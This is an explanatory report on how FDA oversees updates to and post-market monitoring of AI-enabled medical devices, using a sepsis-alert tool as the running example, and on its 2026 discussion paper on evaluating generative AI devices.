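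A more serious limitation is that the strict rule assumes stable conditions, although a change in patients or practice is one of the main reasons to retrain. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of old and new versions change over time, inferior updates sometimes looked better and passed. Sensitivity under the strict rule ended at 0.633, against 0.773 for the original model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up, notes that the earlier methods control errors only if the data distribution stays the same, and looks for rules that work when it shifts.

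Feng and colleagues suggested that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule for the updates in between. FDA's guidance has no such schedule. The suggestion seems sensible, because a periodic review could catch a decline that every individual test missed.

### Using the same test data again

All these comparisons become unreliable if the maker keeps using the same test patients. The first test is fair because the developers have never seen the results for those patients. Afterwards, they know how well the model did, and perhaps which groups it handled badly. If they adjust the model and test it again on the same patients, they may keep changes that improve results for those patients but not for others. This can happen even if the test records never enter the training data.

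Selection alone can produce the bias. Suppose the developers build ten versions, each with a true sensitivity of 78%, and test them all on the same 400 patients with sepsis. By chance, some versions will score above 78% and others below. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 81% on average. The maker would then report a 3-point improvement that would disappear in new patients. Ten similar versions would make many of the same errors, so the bias would be smaller but not zero.

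FDA asks makers that plan to reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning substantial information about it. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by testing each proposal on data collected after the maker had submitted it. They also mention methods from machine-learning competitions that limit how much entrants can learn from each score when they submit one model after another for testing on the same data. These methods do not work for an update that adds an input nobody recorded for the original test patients.

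Testing each retraining of the sepsis tool on a new test set would require another 40,000 encounters, which a small company may struggle to collect. An independent group could instead hold the test data and tell the developers only whether the update passed. Each result would still reveal a little about the data, so the group would have to replace the patients in it from time to time. This would also help keep the test set current, since patients from 2024 may no longer resemble those the tool is used on in 2028.

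### How widely makers use plans

The number of AI-enabled devices with an authorized plan is hard to determine. FDA's 510(k) database shows whether a particular device has one, and the authorization letter cites the plan's title and version, but the guidance gives no total or breakdown by type of change. By December 2024, FDA had noted that most of the submissions with plans it had reviewed involved machine learning. The agency's six examples are hypothetical, so they show what FDA would accept but not what makers have requested.

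The evidence on devices that update themselves is also limited. Healthcare Dive reported, in an article on the December 2024 guidance, that the AI devices then on the market were locked. FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but regards them as more complex and suggests that makers clearly limit how far the software can change. The maker carries out the changes in all six of FDA's examples, although the ventilator software is updated only at the hospitals where the change applies.

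Continuous updating would be particularly difficult for the sepsis tool. Its software cannot measure a new version's sensitivity until someone has established which patients had sepsis, which takes two physicians in doubtful cases. Automatic updates would have to wait for that review, so they would lose much of their speed advantage. Automatic updating is easier where the true outcome soon appears in the data without anyone's judgment.

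### Changes that nobody foresaw

A plan can cover only the changes the maker thought of beforehand, and some of the most valuable ones may be unexpected. In FDA's patient-monitoring example, the maker retrains its software to detect instability better and discovers that the new model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan has no method for testing predictions, so the maker has to file a new submission before it can claim that the software makes them. A maker whose product relies on another company's language model may have even less idea of what will change.

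FDA cannot judge the safety of a change that nobody has described, so a plan for "any improvement" would in effect let the maker authorize its own product. Officials explained in FDA's webinar that a maker can revise its plan through a new submission. A company that meets an unforeseen problem is therefore in much the same position as a company without a plan.

This reply is convincing for new claims and new groups of patients, but less so for emergencies. If a new infection suddenly makes the sepsis tool unreliable, a median review of 134 days is a long time to wait. A well-written plan can help by permitting retraining whenever performance falls, whatever the cause, so the maker does not have to predict the specific infection. The maker would still have to find enough new cases to test the update, and until then the hospital might have to switch the tool off.

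## Monitoring performance after release

A maker can retrain a failing tool under its change plan, and a hospital can switch it off, but only after someone notices the failure. Clinicians are not well placed to do so, because if the share of false sepsis flags rises from four in five last year to six in seven this year, a nurse will see little difference on any given shift. Post-market monitoring, the systematic collection and review of a tool's performance and harms after release, is meant to find such changes.

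### What to watch

A hospital or maker can watch five things. The quickest to measure generally say the least about whether the tool still works.

| | Example of a measure | Usual delay | Common causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with no white cell count | Hours to days | Harmless changes in patients or equipment; testing many inputs at once |
| Outputs | Flags per 1,000 patients | Days to weeks | A real change in how sick the patients are |
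| User behavior | Share of flags that lead to an order within an hour | Days to weeks | Staff shortages; new treatment protocols |
| Confirmed outcomes | Sensitivity, positive predictive value, calibration | Weeks to months | Chance; a new case definition; treatment that the tool prompted |
| Harms | Deaths and late treatment among missed patients | Months to years | Illness that no alert could have changed |

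**Inputs.** If the tool stops receiving a blood test, the share of missing values will jump the same day. Detecting smaller changes requires a statistical test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of a measurement in two periods. A hospital that tested 22 inputs every day at the 5% level would get about one false alarm a day even if nothing had changed. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false when many tests run at once.

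An alarm about a change in a tool's inputs doesn't show that its accuracy has fallen. Drift is a change over time in the data a tool receives, or in how its inputs relate to the outcome. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome does not, as when a hospital starts to treat older patients. In *concept drift*, the relationship itself changes. For example, a new virus might cause the same fever and fast heartbeat as earlier infections but lead to sepsis less often. A check on inputs can miss concept drift completely. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend a separate test of whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, which requires confirmed outcomes.

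If a tool flags an average of 125 in every 1,000 patients, its count will vary by chance between about 105 and 145 in most months with 1,000 patients. A drop to 60 would deserve an immediate check. A steady count is only weak evidence that the tool still works well, because a tool that began to miss elderly patients and wrongly flag younger ones could produce the same number of flags.

**User behavior.** If clinicians used to act on half the flags and now act on a quarter, either the flags have got worse or the staff have tired of them. The hospital has to review a sample of ignored flags to find out which. It also needs to know whether human review catches errors. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports a warning about this from Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray an AI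 tool has read, but a brief glance does not show how often reviewers catch serious mistakes.

**Confirmed outcomes.** A hospital that tracks only the AUC can miss growing errors in predicted risk. In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) simulated a risk model over 12 months as the frequency of the outcome gradually changed. The AUC stayed at about 0.83 throughout, while the average gap between predicted and actual risk grew from 0.02 to 0.12. Chakraborty designed the simulation to show this effect, so it is not evidence of how often the effect occurs.

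**Harms** matter most to patients, but they are the hardest to use for monitoring. Serious harms are fairly rare, and a patient who dies after a missed alert might have died anyway.

### How long it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a sepsis tool had a sensitivity of 0.90 at release and its true sensitivity has fallen to 0.80. The number of confirmed sepsis cases needed to detect the fall is approximately

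n = [z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (a one-sided test), z₁ is 1.645. If it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, z₂ is 0.84. This gives (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)² ÷ 0.1², or about 69 cases. A hospital with 20 cases a month needs almost three and a half months, and during that time the tool will miss about 14 patients instead of 7.

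Many hospitals would wait longer, and one with 100 cases a year would need more than eight months. Detecting a fall in sensitivity to 0.85 takes 253 cases, which is over a year at 20 cases a month. If the decline affects only a group that makes up 15% of cases, a hospital with 20 cases a month will see three relevant cases a month and need 23 months. All these periods start when the sensitivity falls and exclude the time reviewers take to confirm each case.

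They also assume that reviewers find the patients the tool missed. If nobody recognized a patient's sepsis, the case may never enter the count, and the measured sensitivity will be too high.

Hospitals don't want to wait months before checking the data. But if a hospital runs a new test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. After a few false alarms, staff may start to ignore real ones. Sequential methods solve this by setting the alarm limit for the whole series of tests.

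A *cumulative-sum chart* (CUSUM) is one of the simplest monitoring methods. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, the hospital starts at zero, adds 6 points for every sepsis case the tool misses, and subtracts 1 for every case it catches. The total never goes below zero, so a long good period cannot hide a later decline. When the total reaches a preset limit, the hospital investigates.

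The points for each result depend on how strongly it favors one explanation over the other. A miss is twice as likely at a sensitivity of 0.80 as at 0.90 (20% against 10%), while a catch is only slightly less likely (80% against 90%). On a logarithmic scale, a miss therefore counts about six times as much as a catch. In a typical month with 20 cases, a tool that still has a sensitivity of 0.90 misses two, and the total tends to fall by 6. If its sensitivity has dropped to 0.80, it misses four, and the total tends to rise by 8.

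| Alarm limit | Average time to a false alarm, sensitivity still 0.90 | Average time to detect a fall to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 points | 429 cases (21 months) | 46 cases (2.3 months) |
| 30 points | 923 cases (46 months) | 61 cases (3 months) |

The figures assume that the chart is at zero when the fall happens and that cases are independent. A higher limit reduces false alarms but slows detection, so the hospital has to decide whether false alarms or delays are worse.

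Simpler rules, such as retraining a model after a fixed percentage drop in performance, can perform badly because they do not account for sample size. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) checks models that read medical images and retrains any whose performance has dropped by more than 5% on at least one measure. It flagged 8 of 18 models. For six of the eight, the monitoring images were a random part of the same collection as the original test images, so the patients and scanners had not changed and the system retrained the models in response to differences between samples. It also counted images instead of patients, although one collection had 4,173 images from only 210 people.

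### When a useful tool distorts its own results

Confirmed outcomes can give a misleading picture of a tool's accuracy, even when the hospital has plenty of them. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If clinicians treat all 100 and prevent half of those deteriorations, only 30 patients deteriorate. The observed positive predictive value falls from 60% to 30%, although the model is unchanged.

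Sensitivity appears to fall as well. If another 20 patients deteriorate without a flag, the model has identified 60 of the 80 patients at risk (75%), but sensitivity calculated from the records is 30 of 50 (60%).

A hospital would see the same 30% if treatment did nothing and the model really had lost half its predictive value. Collecting more data of this kind won't show which of the two explanations is right. Retraining on the data could be dangerous, because the new model would learn that patients with these signs usually do well and might stop flagging them. Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is, as when sepsis alerts prompt the orders that later count towards the diagnosis.

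Research on causal monitoring, which tries to estimate what would have happened without the tool, offers several remedies. The most reliable is to hide the flag for a random sample of flagged patients and see how many deteriorate. In this example, the hospital would have to hide 93 flags to estimate the positive predictive value within 10 percentage points, and up to about 28 of those patients would suffer a deterioration that treatment could have prevented. Clinicians would recognize and treat some of them anyway, which would reduce the harm but bring back part of the distortion. Hiding flags is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the tool helps, or when the hospital does it only for scores close to the threshold, although the result then applies only to borderline patients.

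A hospital can avoid the experiment by studying flagged patients whom clinicians chose not to treat. These patients are usually healthier than the treated ones. If clinicians treat the 70 sickest-looking of 100 flagged patients and 10 of the other 30 deteriorate, the predictive value calculated from the untreated group will be 33% when the true figure is 60%. Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. The correction works only if the record contains the reasons for treatment, and it may not if a physician acted on how the patient looked. The correction also fails if clinicians treat everyone with a very high score, because there are no similar untreated patients to compare them with.

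Another option is to choose an outcome that treatment cannot change. Reviewers can ask whether the patient had sepsis when the flag appeared, instead of whether the patient later got worse. This requires careful record review and doesn't help with a tool that predicts an event that has not yet begun. For a tool like the one in this example, a hospital that will not hide flags has to accept an estimate whose assumptions it can't fully check.

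### Event reports, recalls and conditions

For most devices, the law requires much less than this kind of monitoring and relies mainly on reports of individual events. Makers, importers and the facilities that use devices must all report certain events (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). A maker must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It usually has 30 days to report, or five working days if it has to act quickly to prevent a substantial risk to public health. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but may choose whether to report malfunctions.

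FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). If a problem calls for correcting or removing a device, the maker usually starts a recall voluntarily. A software recall often means an update or a warning to users, and the product stays in use.

FDA can also require a further study when it grants premarket approval, but few AI-enabled devices are approved this way. For class II devices, it can require monitoring through special controls, as it did for sepsis tools. It can also order surveillance of some class II and III devices, for example where a failure would probably have serious health consequences. For other AI-enabled devices, the main protections are event reports and the maker's quality system.

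### What the event reports contain

Babic and colleagues studied MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 for AI devices cleared through 510(k). They matched 823 devices to 943 reports. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). This doesn't show that these two products are worse than others, because MAUDE doesn't record how often devices are used, and their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

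The number of reports is a poor guide to risk. Of the reports, 91% were classified as malfunctions and 9% as injuries. Two concerned deaths of glucose monitor users, but neither indicated that the monitor was responsible. In another case, a heart test gave a false negative because of an analyst's mistake, but the report counted as an injury from the device. By contrast, a patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both were about emergency alerts that failed to reach the intended recipients.

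None of the reports included the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general. Location matters because a learned model's accuracy can differ greatly between hospitals.

The main weakness of these reports, which better forms would not fix, is that each describes one event, while a decline in accuracy shows only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. This is not a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance have the disease, something is wrong with the device, and no single patient's record would show it.

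The same is true of the sepsis tool. At 20 cases a month, a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the number of missed patients from about 24 a year to about 48. Nothing distinguishes the additional 24 from the misses that the hospital expected. Physicians who find a tool useless may also ignore it instead of reporting a problem.

Babic and colleagues propose that makers send FDA a quarterly update if they have significantly changed the training data or if the conditions of use have changed. Makers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. This would give FDA information that MAUDE now lacks. However, makers can report only the changes they know about, and they may not know, for example, that a hospital has opened a cancer ward.

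### What recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

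Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, modeled the time from authorization to recall, which allows for the shorter history of newer devices. They used the 903 devices from the audit by Windecker and colleagues, of which 43 (4.8%) had been recalled after a median of 458 days. Of the devices with a reported clinical study, 2.6% had been recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one. The link was weaker after adjustment. Devices whose summaries left it unclear whether there was a study were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with one, but the 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with no difference.

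The two studies cover largely the same devices, so they should not count as independent confirmation. A link between weak evidence and recalls is plausible, but neither study can show that better testing would have prevented the recalls. Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest investors may press for early launches. Larger sales and better record-keeping could also explain some of the gap.

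Recalls are also a poor measure of drift. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software, so many recalls probably have little to do with the AI model. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that the maker did not label as recalls, so a model's decline may never appear in their data if the maker corrects it through a routine update.

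Lin and colleagues, whose audit of public summaries found large gaps, report adverse events for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for other 510(k) devices. The lower rates could mean that the software is fairly safe or, equally, that its failures are harder to see than a broken catheter. The reporting system provides no way to tell which explanation is right.

### FDA's 2025 request for comment

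In the autumn of 2025, FDA sought help with these problems in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025). It asked what organizations measure, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. It also asked about users' behavior, privacy, and the incentives and barriers that affect monitoring. FDA was most interested in methods already used on a large scale in clinical care. It said that the document was for discussion and did not propose policy. Comments closed on December 1, 2025.

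Device makers mostly argued against new rules, according to *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The trade groups AdvaMed and MDMA, and the endoscope maker Olympus, wanted FDA to rely on the existing quality system. MDMA listed the system's requirements on feedback, complaints, faulty products and improvement, and Olympus added that makers already collect device logs and complaints. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and care providers, wanted mandatory studies for high-risk devices and lighter oversight for others.

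The American Hospital Association wanted FDA to change event reporting. It objected that the categories of malfunction, injury and death do not cover problems specific to AI, such as bias and drift.

The makers are right that the quality system already requires them to collect feedback, and a good company could do this with a chart like the one above. But the rules don't require a company to measure sensitivity or set an alarm limit. A company could rely mostly on complaints, and a gradual decline in sensitivity may not prompt any. The hospitals' proposal has a similar limit, because a new category for drift helps only after someone has detected it.

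*FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) describes another proposal, from researchers in Germany and at Oxford, to build mandatory feedback into the tool's screens. This would make reporting easier and could reveal confusing displays quickly. It would be less useful for missed cases, since a user who gets no alert has nothing to comment on.

The work since then has mainly been research and data collection. ECRI had answered the request in December 2025. On August 25, 2026, ECRI (2026) extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors involving AI. The network has taken confidential reports on medical technology since 1972, and ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each one, according to HIT Consultant. FDA then gave ECRI a contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use, which ECRI (2026) announced on December 3. In November, Schabacker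 had described the work as developing an evaluation framework and said that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. FDA's device center is also working with university researchers on evaluation methods, according to University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

FDA's August 2026 paper on generative AI, which also covered monitoring, drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

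### Maker or hospital

The hospital has the patient records and knows when it has changed a laboratory system or opened a new ward. The manufacturer understands the model, sells it to many hospitals and is the only one that can repair it. FDA's special controls hold manufacturers of sepsis tools responsible for monitoring, but a manufacturer cannot calculate sensitivity unless hospitals supply outcomes, and the controls do not bind hospitals.

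Pooling data from several hospitals lets a maker detect a decline that affects all of them sooner. Ten hospitals with 100 sepsis cases a year each would together collect the 69 cases in less than a month, whereas one hospital alone would need more than eight months. But pooling can hide a serious failure at one hospital. If sensitivity falls to 0.80 at one of the ten and stays at 0.90 at the others, the pooled figure falls only to 0.89. Detecting that would take about 5,700 cases, or almost six years. The maker therefore needs to run a separate chart for each hospital as well as a pooled one, and to allow for the additional false alarms that come with more charts.

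Reviewing records also costs money. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month, 20 of them with sepsis, would get about 116 flags a month from a tool with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. If each record took ten minutes to review, checking the flagged patients would take 19 hours a month. Checking all 1,000, which is the surest way to find missed cases, would take 167 hours, about a full-time job. Software can apply a published definition of sepsis to the records at far lower cost, but the results depend on that definition.

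Paragon Health Institute (2025), a health policy think tank, warned that hospitals will not adopt monitoring widely if it costs too much or burdens staff. It proposed limiting special monitoring to tools whose output is unpredictable and whose errors could cause real harm. Makers would periodically retest these tools on existing test data, and health systems would pool their results in registries to reveal adverse trends. Limiting the work to risky tools makes sense. But retesting a locked model on old data cannot detect drift, because the model will give the same answers to the same records every time. The registries would have to detect drift instead, and they would need results for each hospital to avoid the averaging problem.

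If hospitals pay for monitoring, those with the fewest cases and the smallest budgets will monitor least, although they may differ most from the hospitals where the maker tested the tool. A maker that pays will pass on the cost in its price, but it can spread that cost across all its customers. However, it has little commercial reason to look hard for a decline in its own product's performance. The maker should probably still pay for confirming outcomes, with each hospital's results going to that hospital and to an outside body such as a registry. Hospitals can track missing inputs, flag counts and staff responses themselves, since this takes little more than a weekly report from the record system.

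Harvey (2026) observed in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. Harvey argued that this will benefit patients only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring. In the US, hospitals' participation in ECRI's work is voluntary.

Hospitals also have to decide in advance what happens after an alarm. Schabacker asked them, "Who has the authority?" They need to settle who can override the tool immediately, who can suspend it across a unit, and who decides when it is safe to use again. Suspending a sepsis tool is also risky, because staff may have come to rely on its alerts. The hospital needs a substitute ready, such as regular manual screening, before it switches the tool off.

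## Evaluating generative tools with open-ended outputs

The methods so far depend on sorting outputs into right and wrong. For example, reviewers establish whether a patient had sepsis and then check whether the tool raised a flag. A generative tool writes text, such as a draft radiology report or advice to a patient, which can be correct except for one dangerous sentence. Most of these tools run on a *large language model*, which composes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many makers build on a *foundation model*, a general-purpose model that another company develops and supplies to many customers.

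### Why free text is harder to test

The sepsis tools take a fixed list of inputs, but patients can describe chest pain to a generative tool in any words. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes FDA as acknowledging that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing on a representative sample.

The same question can also get different answers. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice 2% of the time in response to one particular patient question. A tester who asks it once will probably see a safe answer, and would have to ask it 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous one. Long conversations add to the risk. If 99.5% of replies are safe and errors are independent, about 9.5% of conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one unsafe reply.

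Generative tools also have no single reference answer. Two radiologists can describe the same X-ray in different words and both be right, so someone has to judge whether each difference matters. Finally, the developer of the foundation model may update or retire it even if the device maker changes nothing. Prenosis could lock its sepsis algorithm before validating it, but a maker that uses another company's model may be unable to do so.

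### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

FDA addressed these problems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper published on August 18, 2026, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thought the paper's ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes but its ideas for monitoring may need new powers. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

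FDA suggests judging the risk of each software function by what it does and by the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. A function may give non-directive information (such as a heart risk score), give information that directs someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act with full autonomy.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) sets out FDA's examples of how risk varies between uses. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department carries a lot of risk, even though the software only provides information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

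FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would make no difference. A function may rank higher if it serves patients, who usually can't check the answer. FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions.

Covington pointed out that the grid does not settle whether a function is a device, how a function's position on it relates to the three risk classes, or how much evidence each position requires. Industry seems fairly comfortable with the idea of the grid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two axes but asked FDA to refine them and to exclude software that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

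### Three tools on the grid

The table places three tools on FDA's axes. FDA has not said which evidence goes with each position, so the last column is inferred from the kinds of test FDA describes.

| Tool | What it does | Consequence of a wrong output | Evidence it might need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to edit | Non-directive information | Moderate to severe, such as a missed collapsed lung | Expert review of drafts from past X-rays; silent running; a reader study with some faulty drafts |
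| Gives talking therapy by phone, with clinicians supervising | Supervised action | Limited to moderate | Live sessions with volunteers; tests of the safety alerts; a study of patients' symptoms |
| Tells patients whether chest pain needs emergency care | Action-directing information | Severe | Trained actors, including some with unusual symptoms; a prospective study of missed emergencies and needless visits |

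The therapy tool is modeled on a real product, Limbic's Unpacked. *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device* (Giese, 2026) rates the tool's consequences as limited because the tool excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders. That rating seems slightly too low, because a patient can become suicidal after enrolling, and safety then depends on the software detecting the risk and a clinician responding in time.

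The tools also differ in how often their makers can reuse test data. An X-ray stays the same whatever the software writes about it, so the maker can test every new version on the same images, with the usual precautions against tuning to them. In a conversation, each reply affects what the patient says next. Giese therefore argues that recorded conversations and silent running can't test an interactive tool, and that a major update may require a new study with live participants. This would make updates expensive for the tools whose underlying models change most often.

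### Benchmarking and clinical confirmation

FDA would test the finished device, including its instructions, safeguards and screens, because a good result for the foundation model alone is weak evidence about the product. Testing would begin with *benchmarking*, or standardized tests outside patient care. FDA lists ten elements. Some concern safety, such as recognizing an emergency, staying within the intended use when a user tries to go beyond it, and expressing uncertainty. A chatbot would fail if it sent everyone to the emergency department or reassured everyone. Other elements cover clinical skills, including drug-dose calculations and follow-up questions, and consistent performance across repeated runs, rewordings, dialects and patient groups.

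A single benchmark score can hide how many risky messages a detector misses. Limbic tested its detector for messages about suicide or abuse on 2,626 messages and reported an F1 score of 0.69, according to Giese. F1 combines sensitivity, the share of risky messages caught, with positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 56% positive predictive value scores 0.69, as does one with those figures reversed, but the first would miss 10% of risky messages and the second 44%. A reviewer therefore needs both figures.

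*Clinical confirmation* would follow, under conditions closer to real use. FDA describes five approaches, in rising order of rigor: past patient data, silent running, sessions with trained actors, independent clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study. FDA would not necessarily require a prospective study for every device.

An evaluation's result depends heavily on what the tool is compared with. WSGR, a law firm, notes that FDA is considering comparing devices with a panel of clinicians, typical clinicians, or the care patients would have had without the device, which may be none. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice in 8% of cases, typical physicians give wrong advice in 5%, and patients without help choose wrongly in 20%. The chatbot does worse than physicians but much better than no help. Comparing it with no help is fair only if its users had no access to a physician,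 and some who did may stop calling one once they have the chatbot.

Lenz raised the more basic objection that FDA does not discuss how to write requirements for software whose outputs vary, even though makers derive their acceptance criteria from written requirements. A maker can write requirements for particular dangers, but failures that nobody thought of are a harder problem. For example, the maker of the chest-pain tool could require that fewer than 1% of conversations describing a heart attack end without advice to seek emergency care. The tool would pass at 95% confidence if 300 suitable test conversations contained no such failure.

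### Whether software can qualify like a physician

FDA says its approach is inspired, at a high level, by how clinicians qualify. Examiners can't test a medical student on every possible patient, so they sample the student's knowledge and then supervise practice. Eglovitch reported that FDA cited two recent studies that called for regulating generative AI this way, with licensing exams, supervised use and periodic reassessment.

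Limbic's research shows how such an assessment can work. In a *Nature Medicine* study that Giese describes, Rollwage and colleagues (2026) randomized 227 people with concerns such as low mood or worry to one live session with a licensed therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's software, which screens messages and checks replies. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts on a scale used to assess human therapists, without knowing who or what had led each session. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 and the models alone 3.2. About three quarters of the AI-led sessions passed a mark that only the top tenth of human-led sessions reached.

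This is impressive, and hard to attribute to rater bias. But the scale measures how competent a session looks in a transcript, and the study did not test whether patients recovered. It also involved single sessions with volunteers who reported no risk of harming themselves, whereas Unpacked treats people with depression over many sessions.

The comparison with physicians also has deeper problems. Examiners rely on their knowledge of people when they test people. A physician who can adjust a dose for kidney failure can almost certainly also remember what the patient said two minutes ago, but a language model might be able to adjust the dose and not remember what the patient said. Public exam questions may also be in the model's training data, which would inflate its score. FDA is therefore asking whether outside organizations could keep test sets secret.

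A fault in a widely used model can appear on the same day in every hospital that uses it, whereas a physician's blind spot harms only that physician's patients. Physicians, unlike models, can be sued or lose their license, and a vendor can replace a model overnight without changing its name. Comparing models to physicians is useful for deciding what to test, but it does not justify accepting less evidence for software than for other devices of similar risk.

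### AI models as graders

Expert review of free text is slow and expensive, so device makers want another language model to do much of it. FDA seems open to this. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, quotes the agency as expecting graders, including language models, to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Innolitics suggests that clinicians could review 1,000 of 10,000 reports to train a grader, which would then review the rest.

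A grader makes mistakes too, and they distort the result. Suppose 4% of draft reports contain a serious error. A grader that catches 90% of the faulty reports (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the sound ones (its specificity) will fail 8.4% of all reports, more than double the true rate. The maker can correct for this:

true error rate = (share failed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

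This gives (0.084 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85, or 4%. But if the grader's specificity is 94%, the grader will fail 9.4% of reports, and a maker that still assumes 95% will report an error rate of about 5.1%. The clinicians' sample limits how accurate the correction can be. A sample of 1,000 reports would contain about 40 faulty ones, enough to estimate the grader's sensitivity only to within about 9 percentage points.

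Overall agreement with human reviewers is a poor test of an AI grader. In 2024, Innolitics proposed that human auditors should accept more than 95% of a grader's verdicts. But if 4% of reports are faulty, a grader that passes every report will meet that threshold by agreeing with clinicians 96% of the time, while catching none of the faulty ones. The grader may also share a mistake with the model it grades, such as relying on the same outdated guideline. Clinicians are more likely to notice the mistake if they judge the report before seeing the grader's verdict, just as physicians do better when they make their own diagnosis first.

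Limbic used a language model to score 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of its products. It checked the model's scores against the clinicians' ratings from the randomized study, and clinicians independently scored another 128 transcripts. These checks can show whether average scores are about right, but they protect much less well against rare dangers. A random sample of 128 sessions has a 53% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one session out of 200.

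### Foundation models and agents

In 2024, FDA staff listed foundation models that the device maker doesn't control as a difficulty. The 2026 paper offers a partial remedy, a voluntary *master file*. The model's developer would give FDA confidential details, such as the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and how the developer will announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, compared this with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can show FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company.

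A file would not authorize the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) noted, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. FDA suspects that developers have little incentive to disclose. A company that sells a model to millions of customers may not care much about a few device makers, unless those makers choose suppliers partly by whether they disclose.

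The file also can't prevent the model from changing, but a device maker can negotiate advance notice and the right to stay on one version, and can rerun its tests regularly to detect unannounced updates. Good software design can also limit the effect of a change. Limbic tried its software with GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. The models differed in quality on their own but performed similarly inside the software. Giese suggests that such results could support a change plan for switching models, although the software's controls may also prevent the product from benefiting from a better model.

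*Agentic* systems plan and carry out several steps, often using other software. One might read a patient's record, order a blood test and book an appointment. FDA proposes no separate regime for them, and some do work that device law does not cover. For those that are devices, FDA suggests testing whether the system detects errors returned by other programs and waits for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible. An early mistake can carry through every later step, so checking only the final message is not enough.

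### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker does more monitoring afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any model change, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift.

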